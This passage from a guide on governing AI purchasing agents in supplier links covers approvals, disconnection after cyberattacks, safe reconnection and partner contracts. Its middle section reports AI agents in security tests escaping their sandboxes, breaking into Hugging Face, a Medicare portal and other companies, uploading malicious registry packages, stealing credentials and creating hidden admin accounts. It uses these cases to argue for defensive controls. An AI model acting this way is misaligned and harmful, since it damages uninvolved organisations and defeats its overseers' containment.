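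The approval screen should show the current limit, the final terms and any change since the manager last looked. The threshold, like an order cap, should also apply to the total over a period, so that an agent can't avoid it by splitting a purchase. The agent can ask the supplier to hold the price for a day so that the offer doesn't expire during the review.

A cancellation period is the only one of these controls that still works after acceptance. If the manager noticed the mistake on Friday morning, the buyer could still cancel, as long as the supplier had agreed to the period in advance. The buyer also needs a way to find bad deals before 3 p.m., such as a morning report of all purchases above the current limits. Otherwise, the first person to see the deal may be the clerk who pays the invoice three weeks later.

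The supplier bears much of the cost, because it has to keep the servers available for a day without knowing whether the sale will stand, and it may charge more in return. Free cancellation also invites abuse, since a buyer's agent could accept offers from three suppliers, keep the best and cancel the others. A small cancellation fee would discourage this, though a company correcting a real mistake would have to pay it too.

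A company doesn't need all four controls on every deal. The fresh check is fast enough to use every time, and a structured confirmation makes sense whenever agents have negotiated terms in free text. Approval and cancellation periods are more useful for deals that are expensive or hard to reverse. It may be more important for a manager to review a $3,000 order for custom-cut steel than a $14,500 order for standard servers that the supplier would take back.

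## Keeping a company's own agents from acting on outsiders

An agent can act on an organisation that never agreed to deal with it, and controls on negotiation don't cover this. In 2026, agents belonging to the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems that nobody had meant them to touch. Most of these cases arose in testing, and the agents worked through the open internet or public software registries. None involved EDI, a supplier portal or any other standing link between trading partners, but they are still the best available evidence of what agents may do to outsiders without being told to.

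### Break-ins during security tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The test, called ExploitGym, ran in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got around the controls on 8 July, reached the internet and looked for the answers there instead of solving the tasks. They inferred that the solutions might be on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

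Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, starting with users' credentials they had found on the public internet. They took further credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also stored material in someone's account at another company and relayed requests through an application belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal. Neither owner had any connection to the test.

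Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, with the help of its own AI-based monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by autonomous AI agents, but the company did not know whose they were and reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's systems led its staff to connect that activity to the intrusion, and they told Hugging Face on 20 July.

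Anthropic then went through 141,006 runs of its own security tests and found six in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said that they had no internet access. They did have it, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environment. The models therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise, with these results:

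- The fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems.
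- An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July and sent notices on 27 July. The two organisations it first managed to reach had noticed nothing, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded again that it was in a simulation. The unreleased model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. Even the unreleased model stopped only after the break-in, so a company can't rely on a model's judgement to protect outsiders.

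### Research tasks that went too far

Two other cases seem to have begun as ordinary requests for information. On 11 and 12 May 2026, automated accounts submitted more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby software. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attribute the submissions to agents inside OpenAI in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. The packages retrieved documents from UK local government websites, which anyone could have read in a browser, so the agents' task was probably to look something up. Some packages also tried to steal RubyGems users' API keys. The registry's maintainers noticed at once and stopped new registrations for four days, which also blocked uninvolved developers.

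OpenAI's agents probably carried out the attack, but this is unconfirmed. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, though anyone could have chosen those names. In the commentary *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) is more persuaded by the attack's resemblance to an incident on some disused wikis, where OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own. According to Adlam (2026), in *RubyGems May Attack*, RubyGems can't establish from its own evidence who was responsible, and it found no sign that the attempts to steal keys succeeded. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that OpenAI was investigating in mid-September. Willison notes that, according to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems of any involvement in the four months before they published.

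The best-documented case happened in Australia. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, did not notice the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing past runs, had a written record of it by 12 August and emailed the agency on 10 September.

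The agent retrieved both public and non-public files, according to the government's account in Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also said the agent had written files to the server. OpenAI's public statement, quoted in Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names. But the email to Services Australia acknowledged that the agent had created a small test file, which supports Albanese's statement that it wrote to the server.

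There are probably more cases. Fortune (2026) reported in September that independent researchers had found other websites where agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had acted without permission. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI was still notifying parties affected less seriously by its models.

### What carries over to a partner link

In several of these cases, the agent turned to an outside system after failing at its task by the intended route. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the model had been unable to reach its fictional target. The Australian agent had just failed at another institution.

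Companies will give their agents impossible tasks too, usually without knowing it. Suppose a manufacturer tells its purchasing agent to buy 400 compressors by Friday, but every approved supplier has sold out. The agent might open an account with an unknown supplier in the company's name, or reserve stock at ten distributors at once. It helps to tell the agent that reporting failure is acceptable and when to stop trying. These instructions are easy to add, but the agent may not follow them, so they can't replace the controls below.

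A purchasing agent is much less likely to break into a supplier's systems than these test agents were. OpenAI's models ran without the safeguards in its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, adding the software and standing instructions from those products cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Rare behaviour can still add up. If an agent oversteps in one task out of 50,000 and a company runs 5,000 tasks a day, it should expect a case about every ten days. (These rates are invented.)

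An agent that already holds a partner's credentials doesn't need to break in to the partner's systems. Something similar happened on a small scale inside OpenAI, which had given its agents a shared credential for downloading software packages from an internal store. The agents used the credential to leave one another notes in the store, which became the message board. They exploited no flaw at that stage.

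On a partner link, an agent told to keep a factory supplied might place orders it intends to cancel, to hold the stock. It might also mark every order as urgent to get ahead of other customers. No public case shows an agent doing either to a real supplier, so the risk is inferred from how agents have behaved elsewhere.

Such misuse would be harder to spot than the attack on Hugging Face. The supplier would see well-formed requests from a known customer, and safeguards against hacking would not flag a changed delivery date. The customer might also have to honour any orders the agent placed. But the agent could do only what its account permits, and the supplier would know which company to contact.

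### Controls on outgoing traffic

The most basic control is a list of the outside systems that each agent may contact. OpenAI is now restricting its research systems to a small set of approved destinations. Its agents already had no direct internet access in July, but they reached the internet through a permitted internal service that could fetch material from outside. Whoever draws up the list therefore also has to check what each permitted service can reach.

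A company should also test the block by trying to open an outside web page from the agent's machine. It can do this before the agent's first task and after every change to the network. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines were online, and this check would have revealed it.

On a partner link, the list has to cover actions as well as destinations, because the same address may accept both a harmless query and a costly change. The rules for an invented purchasing agent might look like this:

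| Destination | Permitted | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's order API | Read stock and prices, place orders within the cap | Change the delivery address, create users |
| Supplier portal | Read order status, propose a new delivery date | Change company or bank details |
| Public software registry | Download approved packages | Create an account, upload anything |
| Any other address | Nothing | Everything |

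The rule in the third row would have stopped the uploads to PyPI and RubyGems. Ordinary software should enforce these rules. OpenAI also recommends having a second model review risky actions beforehand. It found that such a reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs it tested. The reviewer helps with actions that fixed rules can't classify, but it can also make mistakes.

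**Credentials.** Kasselman and colleagues' advice to let separate software attach the credentials applies here as well. That software should also reject any request containing a credential it did not attach itself. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and passed them to the others, so keeping the company's own credentials from those agents would not have been enough. Giving each agent its own credential for each partner also makes a strange request easier to trace.

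**Test and live connections.** A test agent should have credentials that work only on the partner's test system, and its machine should be unable to reach the live one. Writing "TEST" in an order's notes is not enough, because a supplier that processes orders automatically may ship the goods anyway. Fictional companies need names that can't belong to anyone. Web addresses ending in `.test` are safe because nobody can register them, and using one would have prevented the mix-up over the real company's address. The agent's instructions should list the systems it may act on. Telling it that everything is simulated is dangerous unless someone has checked that this is true, since Claude relied on a similar assurance when it attacked real companies.

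**Request volume.** A company can cap the number of requests its agent sends to each partner per hour and, separately, the number of destinations the agent contacts for the first time. A purchasing agent that deals with 40 suppliers has no reason to contact 9,000 addresses. The hourly cap also protects a small supplier's portal from overload. These caps do little against harm that takes only a few requests. For example, Claude ran its code on 15 outside systems using a single package.

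**A person who can stop the agent.** OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service and shut it down. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents were back on the internet.

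OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

A company with a purchasing agent can adopt the same rule on a smaller scale. It should name one person who can stop the agent, and a deputy for nights and weekends. Neither should need permission from the department whose orders will be late. Stopping the agent's program may not be enough, because the agent can leave behind access that still works. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

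### Telling the people affected

The delays before notice had different causes. In the table, "discovery" means the date by which the developer had identified its own agents' part in the incident.

| Incident | From first access to discovery | From discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day |
| Anthropic's earliest incidents | At least 85 days | 3 days |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |

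Anthropic mainly needed to find the incidents sooner, and regular reviews of its test records could have done that. OpenAI took weeks to report the Medicare incident after its security team had written it down. (The two delays add up to 83 days in Australian time. Novaknown's figure of 84 appears to combine an American date with an Australian one.)

OpenAI's notice then went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's security staff found it about 36 hours later, during a daily check, and the prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Companies that already trade with each other can avoid such delays by exchanging their security teams' phone numbers in advance. Where no such arrangement exists, the sender should follow up by phone if nobody confirms receipt within a few hours.

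How a company classifies an incident can also affect whether it tells anyone. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI handled the Hugging Face incident as a security breach, but saw the activity on the wikis as another example of misalignment, or behaviour that a model's developers didn't intend. In September, OpenAI said the industry "does not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, according to CTech. The distinction makes little difference to the owner of the affected system, so a simpler rule is to notify them whenever an agent has read or changed something on it without permission. Contracts and general law may also set deadlines for notification.

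The company should send the first notice before it finishes investigating. The notice should give the times of the activity, the accounts and internet addresses the agent used, what the agent read or changed, and whether it has stopped. These details can save the recipient a lot of work. Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran an open model on its own computers instead.

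### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over their agents' break-ins. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, so investigators may first have to settle whether the Act applies. These powers concern the companies that provide the models. A retailer whose purchasing agent misused a supplier's portal would more likely have to answer to the supplier under their contract.

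## Disconnecting a partner and reconnecting safely

When a company can no longer trust what arrives over a link, it can disconnect the link. This keeps out an intruder or a runaway agent, but it also stops the genuine orders, stock figures and delivery times that the partner needs to keep working. Four cyberattacks since 2022 give an idea of how quickly the partner suffers and how much companies depend on their links. That dependence would be the same if a faulty agent had forced the disconnection. The published accounts don't involve AI agents, however, so these cases are no guide to how agents behave during an outage.

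### Kojima and Toyota, 2022

Kojima Industries makes small parts for car interiors, such as cup holders and USB sockets. According to Lee and Hyuga (2023), in *Supply Chain Hack in Japan Provides Warning for Businesses Across the Globe*, attackers broke into one of its business partners and from there reached Kojima's file servers. By 9 p.m. on Saturday 26 February 2022, they had encrypted data on some servers and computers. Kojima noticed at about 11 p.m. and began shutting down its systems before dawn. The Japan Times (2022) reported that the company cut its network to stop the problem from spreading to customers.

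The shutdown left Kojima unable to receive or place orders, according to Jiji Press' *Toyota resumes operations at all Japan plants after cyberattack* (2022). Associated Press' *Toyota restarting Japan plants after malware hits supplier* (2022) says the virus did not affect physical production. But Toyota can't finish a car with a part missing, so on Tuesday 1 March it stopped all 28 production lines at its 14 plants in Japan.

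The stoppage reduced Toyota's output by about 13,000 vehicles, or 5% of a month's domestic production. Lee and Hyuga roughly estimate the cost at $375 million. That is about $29,000 per vehicle, so the figure probably represents the vehicles' sale value. Toyota planned to make up the lost output later that month, which would make the lasting loss much smaller.

All the lines restarted on Wednesday, although Kojima still needed a week or two to restore its network. The two companies had set up a makeshift system for exchanging production data. Toyota Times' *Deepening Ties in Difficult Times* (2023) describes how Kojima staff organised delivery times and destinations on paper boards and sorted boxes of blueprints by hand, with veteran employees helping younger ones who had never worked that way. It says Kojima's systems were almost fully restored within a month, while Lee and Hyuga say operations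 took months to get close to their old routines.

The companies took about three days to arrange the substitute link. If they had prepared one in advance, Toyota might have avoided some or all of the stoppage. A backup link would also have been useful in August 2023, when a fault in Toyota's production order system stopped all 14 plants again. Toyota said at the time that it didn't believe a cyberattack was the cause.

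### Blue Yonder and United Natural Foods

A company can lose its connection to a partner without anyone deciding to disconnect it. Blue Yonder runs cloud software that other companies use to manage warehouses and schedule staff. In November 2024, a ransomware attack disrupted some of these services. ASIS International's *Starbucks, Grocers Revert to Manual Processes After Ransomware Attack* reports that the outage affected around 11,000 Starbucks stores in North America. Some stores scheduled their staff with pen and paper and calculated pay by hand.

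In Britain, the attack hit the systems that supermarkets used to manage warehouses for fresh food. *Supply chains under (cyber) attack* (Rodríguez García and Ponce, 2025) reports that most of Morrisons' warehouses went back to manual processes. Morrisons said its backup processes were getting goods to its stores, but its suppliers said they couldn't fulfil deliveries because of the outage. A company's manual substitute is therefore not enough if its partners still need the missing system. As of 24 November, Blue Yonder had not said when it would restore its services, so its customers couldn't tell whether they needed a plan for two days or two weeks.

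United Natural Foods (UNFI), a large US grocery wholesaler, detected an intruder on 5 June 2025, shut down its own network and served its customers through manual processes. Rodríguez García and Ponce write that UNFI's fulfilment systems were down for almost 10 days and that many Whole Foods stores had empty shelves. They put the lost sales at $350 million or more, not counting the extra cost of manual work and outside experts.

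Restoring an electronic ordering link doesn't clear a backlog in the warehouse. Later in June, UNFI announced that its electronic ordering and invoicing were working again, Grocery Dive reported. But the company described its deliveries only as "more normalized" and didn't say when it would fully recover.

### Ahold Delhaize, 2026

The closest recent case began on Sunday 11 October 2026 at Ahold Delhaize, which owns supermarket chains in Europe and the United States. After detecting suspicious activity, the company took systems offline as a precaution. The shutdown halted distribution centres at Albert Heijn, its largest Dutch chain, according to Dagblad010's *Schappen bij diverse Albert Heijns steeds leger na cyberincident* (2026). An employee at one shop said that small amounts of goods were arriving and that staff didn't know beforehand what they would get.

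Albert Heijn restarted its systems in stages. It resumed deliveries of long-life products to its shops first and then fresh food, according to Hart van Nederland's *Nog altijd lege schappen bij Albert Heijn, maar leveringen komen op gang* (2026). By the evening of 15 October, it said its shops were fully supplied again. Home deliveries took until 23 October, according to Best's *Albert Heijn resumes online deliveries after cyber outage* (2026).

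Delhaize, the group's Belgian chain, also lost its internal supply system. The Brussels Times' *Delhaize supply chain still disrupted following cyberattack* (2026) reports that the chain sent each shop roughly what it had ordered in recent weeks, and a spokesperson said the shelves were well stocked. The contrast with Albert Heijn's empty shelves is some evidence that this substitute worked, though the Belgian chain may simply have lost less. Repeating recent orders needs no data from the shops, so it is a good fallback for a few days, but it works less well as sales move away from the old pattern.

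Ahold Delhaize estimates that the attack will cost it between €200 million and €250 million of sales in the fourth quarter and lower operating profit by €75–100 million, according to *Cyberattack to cost Ahold Delhaize up to €250m in lost sales* (Gore-Langton, 2026). In a company statement on 19 October, its chief executive, Frans Muller, said the investigation so far confirmed that taking the systems offline "was the right decision" (Ahold Delhaize, 2026). That may be true, but the company has published too little about the attack for outsiders to judge.

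### Stopping as little as possible

None of these companies had much choice, because an intruder was inside their networks. A fault in a partner's AI agent usually leaves more options. The company can stop one agent or one type of document and keep the rest of the link open, as in these examples:

| Sign | What to stop | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| One of a customer's agents keeps repeating an order | That agent's messages | Orders from the customer's staff and other agents |
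| A supplier's ship notices no longer match its deliveries | Booking goods into stock from the notices | Deliveries, with staff counting each one |
| A supplier can't confirm a change of bank details by phone | Changes to the supplier's record | Orders, deliveries and payments to the old account |
| Someone uses a partner's credential from an unknown address | That credential | Links that use other credentials, once someone has checked them |
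| A partner finds an intruder and can't tell how far it got | Every link, including remote access and shared folders | Orders by phone |

The first row works only if the supplier can tell the customer's agents apart. The supplier should test this before an emergency by trying to block a single agent for an hour.

A company also has to decide what happens to messages that arrive after the stop. Rejecting them makes the problem obvious to the partner. Holding them for review keeps information that may be useful later, but it can mislead the partner if the EDI software still sends a 997 receipt for each one. The company should either switch off the receipts or tell the partner that it isn't processing the orders.

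**Who may order a stop.** Someone on duty during weekends and holidays must have the authority to cut a link, because attacks often come then. The attack on Kojima came on a Saturday night, and Ahold Delhaize's trouble began on a Sunday afternoon. In a study by the security company Semperis, cited by ASIS International, 86% of participants who had suffered a ransomware attack said it came on a weekend or holiday.

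Holding one agent or one document type does little harm if the alarm turns out to be false, so whoever is on duty in the order department should be able to do it without asking anyone. The security manager on duty should decide whether to cut off a whole partner, after a quick call to someone who knows what the partner will run out of first. If an intruder is already moving through the link, the manager should cut it immediately and make the call afterwards.

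The manager making that decision needs to know how long each side can operate without the link. A shop with a week's stock of batteries can manage without it over a weekend, but if a factory holds only four hours' worth of a part, its supplier should have a substitute ready before cutting the link. Both companies can estimate these times in advance and add them to the inventory of links.

### Keeping essential orders moving by hand

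A hypothetical supplier that normally receives 400 electronic orders a day can't take them all by phone, because at five minutes per call they would require 33 hours of staff time. If 60 of the orders are for goods that customers will run out of within two days, one employee can take those in five hours. The companies need to agree, while the link still works, on which orders the supplier would take by phone.

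Staff also need information that they usually look up on a screen: product codes, normal quantities, delivery addresses and the names of people who may place orders. A copy on paper or on a separate laptop will do, as long as someone updates it. When the supplier takes an order by phone, it should repeat the order back and log it with a number, the product, the quantity and the delivery date. It will need the log when the link reopens.

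Email may be available as a substitute. In October 2026, the building-automation company Loxone was still taking orders by email after it had resumed shipping, according to DysruptionHub's *Loxone resumes shipping after cyberattack disrupts orders* (2026). But an attack can also disable email. Kojima also had to restore its website and email server, according to the title of MarkLines' *Kojima Industries resumes website and e-mail server after system failure*.

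Rodríguez García and Ponce, who interviewed more than 40 experts, recommend rehearsing such plans with both the IT staff and the people who run the warehouses. For example, two companies could exchange one product's orders by phone for a morning to find out whether the printed list is out of date.

**Telling the partner.** A company that cuts a link should phone the partner on a number that both sides recorded beforehand. An email is a poor choice even when it works, because an intruder may be reading it. The caller should cover:

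- which link is closed, and since when
- the last order the company processed before closing it
- whether it is holding or rejecting later messages
- how to place urgent orders in the meantime
- when it will call again

The second item prevents a common misunderstanding. If the supplier closed the link at 2 p.m. but had processed orders only up to 1:15 p.m., the customer may believe that an order it sent at 1:30 is on its way.

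Criminals can also use an outage to commit fraud. They can call a customer, claim that the supplier's systems are down and give a new address for orders or a new account for payments. The customer's staff should end the call and ring the supplier on the number they already have.

### How agents could spread the shock

Outages already affect companies that have no link to the one that failed. While Albert Heijn's shelves were emptying, its competitors Jumbo, Lidl and Aldi saw more customers and bought in extra stock, according to Hart van Nederland's *Albert Heijn start systemen weer op, concurrenten merken extra drukte* (2026). Shoppers caused that shift. AI agents might cause a similar one between companies, and faster, but this is an inference from how agents and ordering systems work, and none of the outages described here provides evidence of it.

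Reconnecting a partner can release a backlog of duplicate orders if an agent kept retrying during the outage. Suppose a retailer's agent orders 500 units, gets no acknowledgment and tries again every hour. If it creates a new order each time, a three-day outage leaves 72 orders for a total of 36,000 units. When the link reopens, the supplier's software cannot easily identify 71 of them as copies. The retailer's agent can prevent this by using the same order number for every attempt, so that the supplier can recognise the copies and process the order only once.

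Agents could also take their orders elsewhere, and the outage could then trigger the bullwhip effect again. Suppose ten retailers each buy 500 units a day from the same supplier. When its link fails, each retailer's agent orders 500 units from each of two other suppliers at once, planning to keep whichever order is confirmed first. Together, the two suppliers receive orders for 10,000 extra units, although the retailers need only 5,000. If the suppliers treat all these orders as real demand, they may buy materials for goods that the agents are about to cancel.

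Human buyers also look for alternatives in a shortage, and some rerouting is useful. But buyers need time to call around, and a supplier can tell them during the call that the outage will end by noon. Agents could place all the orders within minutes. If several retailers use the same vendor's agent, it may send them all to the same alternative supplier.

A company can limit the effects of a disconnection by telling its agents about the outage. Once someone marks a supplier as unavailable, the ordering software should stop retrying and hold the orders. A person should approve any switch to another supplier, and the company should order only what it needs from that supplier until the link is likely to reopen. The other supplier can ask new customers whether they have placed the same order elsewhere, although an agent may not answer correctly.

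### What to check before reopening the link

The partner should remove the intruder from its network before installing new credentials, because an intruder who is still there can steal those too. The two companies should then replace every certificate, API key, OAuth token and portal password they used with each other and revoke the old ones. A third company's access may also need replacing, since the attackers reached Kojima through one of its own partners.

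France's cybersecurity agency gave similar advice in October 2026, after attackers took control of refrigeration systems in hundreds of shops. It told shops to reconnect the refrigerators only over a secure connection, to install updates and to change passwords, according to *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (Leicester and Corder, 2026). The attacks were "likely still underway" at the time, so a shop that reconnected without taking these steps could have lost its stock again.

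The company also needs evidence that the partner is clean. One example of what a partner can provide is the Japanese company Omikenshi's letter to its trading partners about a ransomware attack on 16 March, *弊社システム障害に関する調査結果のご報告（最終報）* (2026). Outside investigators confirmed that the attackers had used stolen credentials to enter through Omikenshi's remote-access system, and that data had gone from a particular server to an outside storage service. They also found that the attackers might have set up a way to control systems remotely.

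This is useful detail, but Omikenshi sent the final letter in July, about four months after the attack. Few companies can go without a supplier for that long. A shorter set of questions can support an earlier decision:

- When did the intruder first get in, and what is the evidence for that date?
- Could it reach the system that writes the messages to us?
- How did the partner close the way in, and who checked?
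- Could the intruder have changed an AI agent's instructions, tools or saved memory?

A partner may rebuild its servers but overlook its agent's saved memory, and restore the agent from a backup whose memory contains a planted instruction. The safest course is to start the agent with an empty memory and instructions that a person has read.

If an agent's own error caused the stop, there may be no intruder to remove. The partner should then explain the fault and run the corrected agent many times on the material that caused it.

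When the answers are incomplete, the companies can still trade over a separate link that doesn't touch the affected network. Toyota and Kojima did something like this with their makeshift system. The permanent link can then reopen in steps. For an invented retailer whose supplier restocks it automatically, they might be:

1. The companies exchange sample documents on test systems with the new credentials.
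2. The retailer counts its stock, and the supplier enters the result as a new starting figure.
3. For three days, a person at the supplier reviews each shipment before it leaves.
4. Unattended processing resumes with a low cap on quantities, which the supplier raises after two weeks without errors.

The supplier needs the new count because it has no record of sales made during the outage. If the retailer sold 50 units a day for six days and received no stock, the supplier's figure is 300 units too high. Automatic restocking could then start too late and leave the shelf empty, even though every message since the reconnection was correct.

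### Reviewing the messages that were held

The most predictable mistake comes when the link reopens and the software processes everything in the queue. Suppose a retailer needs 500 units a day and the link is down from Monday to Wednesday. Its ordering software keeps creating an order each day, and these wait in the queue. Meanwhile, staff phone in the same 500 units each day, and the supplier delivers them. On Thursday the queue empties into the supplier's system:

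extra units = 3 orders × 500 units = 1,500

The retailer has now bought 3,000 units to cover three days when it needed only 1,500. None of the queued orders is unusually large, so a cap on the size of each order lets them all through. A check for repeated order numbers misses them too, because the phoned orders have numbers from the supplier's handwritten log. A cap of 1,000 units a day would stop the third order but still let 1,000 extra units through.

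To prevent this, staff have to compare the queue with the log by product and delivery date before releasing anything. The quantities may differ. If the supplier had only 300 units on Tuesday, 200 of the 500 in the queued order are still undelivered, and someone should ask the retailer whether it still wants them.

Other documents need different treatment:

| Held document | What goes wrong if the software processes it without review | What to do |
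|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | The supplier delivers the goods twice | Release only what nobody has ordered by hand |
| Cancellation | The goods may leave before the supplier reads it | Process it before the order it cancels |
| Stock count | The supplier restocks on an old figure | Discard it and use a new count |
| Ship notice | The retailer's records show the goods twice | Compare it with the receipts staff entered by hand |
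| Invoice | The retailer may pay twice | Compare it with payments made during the outage |

A duplicate ship notice can cause a shortage. If staff have already entered the 1,500 units by hand and the queued notices add them again, the retailer's records show 1,500 units that don't exist. Its ordering software may then buy nothing for three days while the real stock runs down.

Cancelling the queue and starting again may be quicker than reviewing it. Albert Heijn cancelled all online orders that shoppers had already placed, according to Transport Online's *Albert Heijn annuleert alle online bestellingen na cybersecurityincident* (2026). Between companies, this works only if both sides delete the same orders. If only the supplier deletes them, the retailer's system may still count the goods as on their way and fail to reorder them.

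The retailer's AI agents should stay paused until this work is finished. An agent that finds three orders without an acknowledgment might send them again, which would add another 1,500 units.

After an intrusion, the company also has to review messages it processed before the disconnection, starting from the day the intruder got in, which may be weeks before anyone noticed. It should check changes to bank details and delivery addresses first, because one false entry can misdirect every later payment or shipment.

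## Agreements, shared records and joint tests

A supplier can cap the orders it accepts from a customer's AI agent, but it can't read the agent's instructions, correct the customer's stock file or find out when the customer changes the agent's model. It also can't take back data it has already sent, such as a price list that the agent saves and later reveals to a competitor. To control these risks, the supplier needs the customer's cooperation, which is easiest to arrange before the companies connect their systems.

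Controlling some risks requires rules for a whole group of companies. Suppose 20 retailers' agents check a small supplier's stock through an API that can handle 6,000 requests an hour. If one retailer limits its agent to an equal share of 300 an hour but the others check constantly, its requests will fail along with theirs. Reid and colleagues point out that voluntary restraint doesn't solve this, because companies that hold back lose out to those that don't. The supplier has to enforce a quota for each retailer.

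A company may also profit from a failure, which gives it little reason to prevent it. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. In markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no way to communicate with each other. Those algorithms were not language models, yet AI agents that set prices could produce the same result. A marketplace operator or competition authority would have to watch for it.

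### Three levels of shared rules

Reid and colleagues, who work at the Gradient Institute in Australia, sort links between agents by the minimum set of rules that binds both sides. Their framework, published in August 2026, has three levels:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations run their own agents under agreed rules.
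- **Open environments:** agents meet without common rules, and nobody vouches for a stranger.

The level of governance determines who can fix a problem. Under singular governance, a company can change or stop any of the agents. Under federated governance, it controls only its own agents and must rely on the agreement or the shared platform's operator to deal with the rest. In an open environment, it can restrict its own agent or help build voluntary standards, which other companies may ignore.

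Federated governance has two parts, an agreement between the companies and the shared technology that carries their messages. EDI partners have long had both, through a contract and a standard document format. The framework's examples are mostly marketplaces, insurers and freight brokers, so the placement of EDI and portals in this table is inferred from the framework's definitions.

| Link | Level | Who sets the rules | What a company can do about another's agent |
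|---|---|---|---|
| A retailer's stock agent and its ordering agent | Singular | The retailer | Not applicable, since it owns both |
| EDI or VMI between two companies | Federated | Both, by contract | Enforce the contract, or limit the link |
| Supplier portal | Federated | The buyer | The buyer can suspend an account. The supplier can complain or leave |
| Marketplace with registered sellers and enforced terms | Federated | The operator | Report it to the operator |
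| Open agent marketplace where anyone can offer a service | Open | Nobody | Refuse to deal with it, or allow only harmless actions |

A supplier portal creates a conflict of interest because the buyer writes the rules and has a stake in every transaction. A marketplace operator has a similar conflict if it sells its own goods there.

Part of a transaction can also move from one level to another. Suppose a supplier receives an order by EDI, and its agent finds a shipping service in a public directory and sends it the delivery details. The contract between supplier and customer doesn't bind that service, and there may be no person checking the directory. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute which found that, among tools that agents can connect to, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

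The framework draws on published research and on consultations with companies, including marketplaces, insurers and agent start-ups. It does not test controls, so it can help a company work out who can act on a risk but not how well a control would work. The consultations found that companies rarely connect agents to one another on purpose, even internally. Many trading partners therefore probably still have time to agree on terms before agents operate at both ends of their link.

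### What to add to a trading partner agreement

A trading partner agreement is a contract that sets how two companies exchange electronic documents and what those documents commit them to. If either company starts using an agent, the agreement needs new terms. These examples are for an invented retailer and supplier.

| Subject | Example of a term |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Each company says which messages an agent sends without human review, and names the person responsible for the agent |
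| Meaning of key terms | "Deadline" means arrival at the retailer's warehouse, in local time |
| Limits on authority | The retailer's agent may order up to $20,000 a day, and the supplier rejects anything above that |
| Changes | Five working days' written notice of a new model, new tools or new instructions that affect orders |
| Incidents | A phone call within four hours of discovering an error or a break-in that affects the other company |
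| Records | Both companies keep signed logs and the original messages for two years |
| Use of data | The supplier's agent may use sales figures to restock the retailer, but not for other customers |
| Losses | The company whose agent made the error pays, unless the other skipped an agreed check |

**Disclosure** of agent use lets the partner adjust its precautions. A supplier that knows an agent writes the orders can test the agent, or ask for fixed fields instead of free text. Consumer payments already allow such disclosure. With Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, the shop and both banks can see that an agent made the purchase, according to Reid and colleagues. It also helps to disclose which model the agent uses, because if both companies use the same one, the supplier's agent may accept a mistake made by the retailer's agent.

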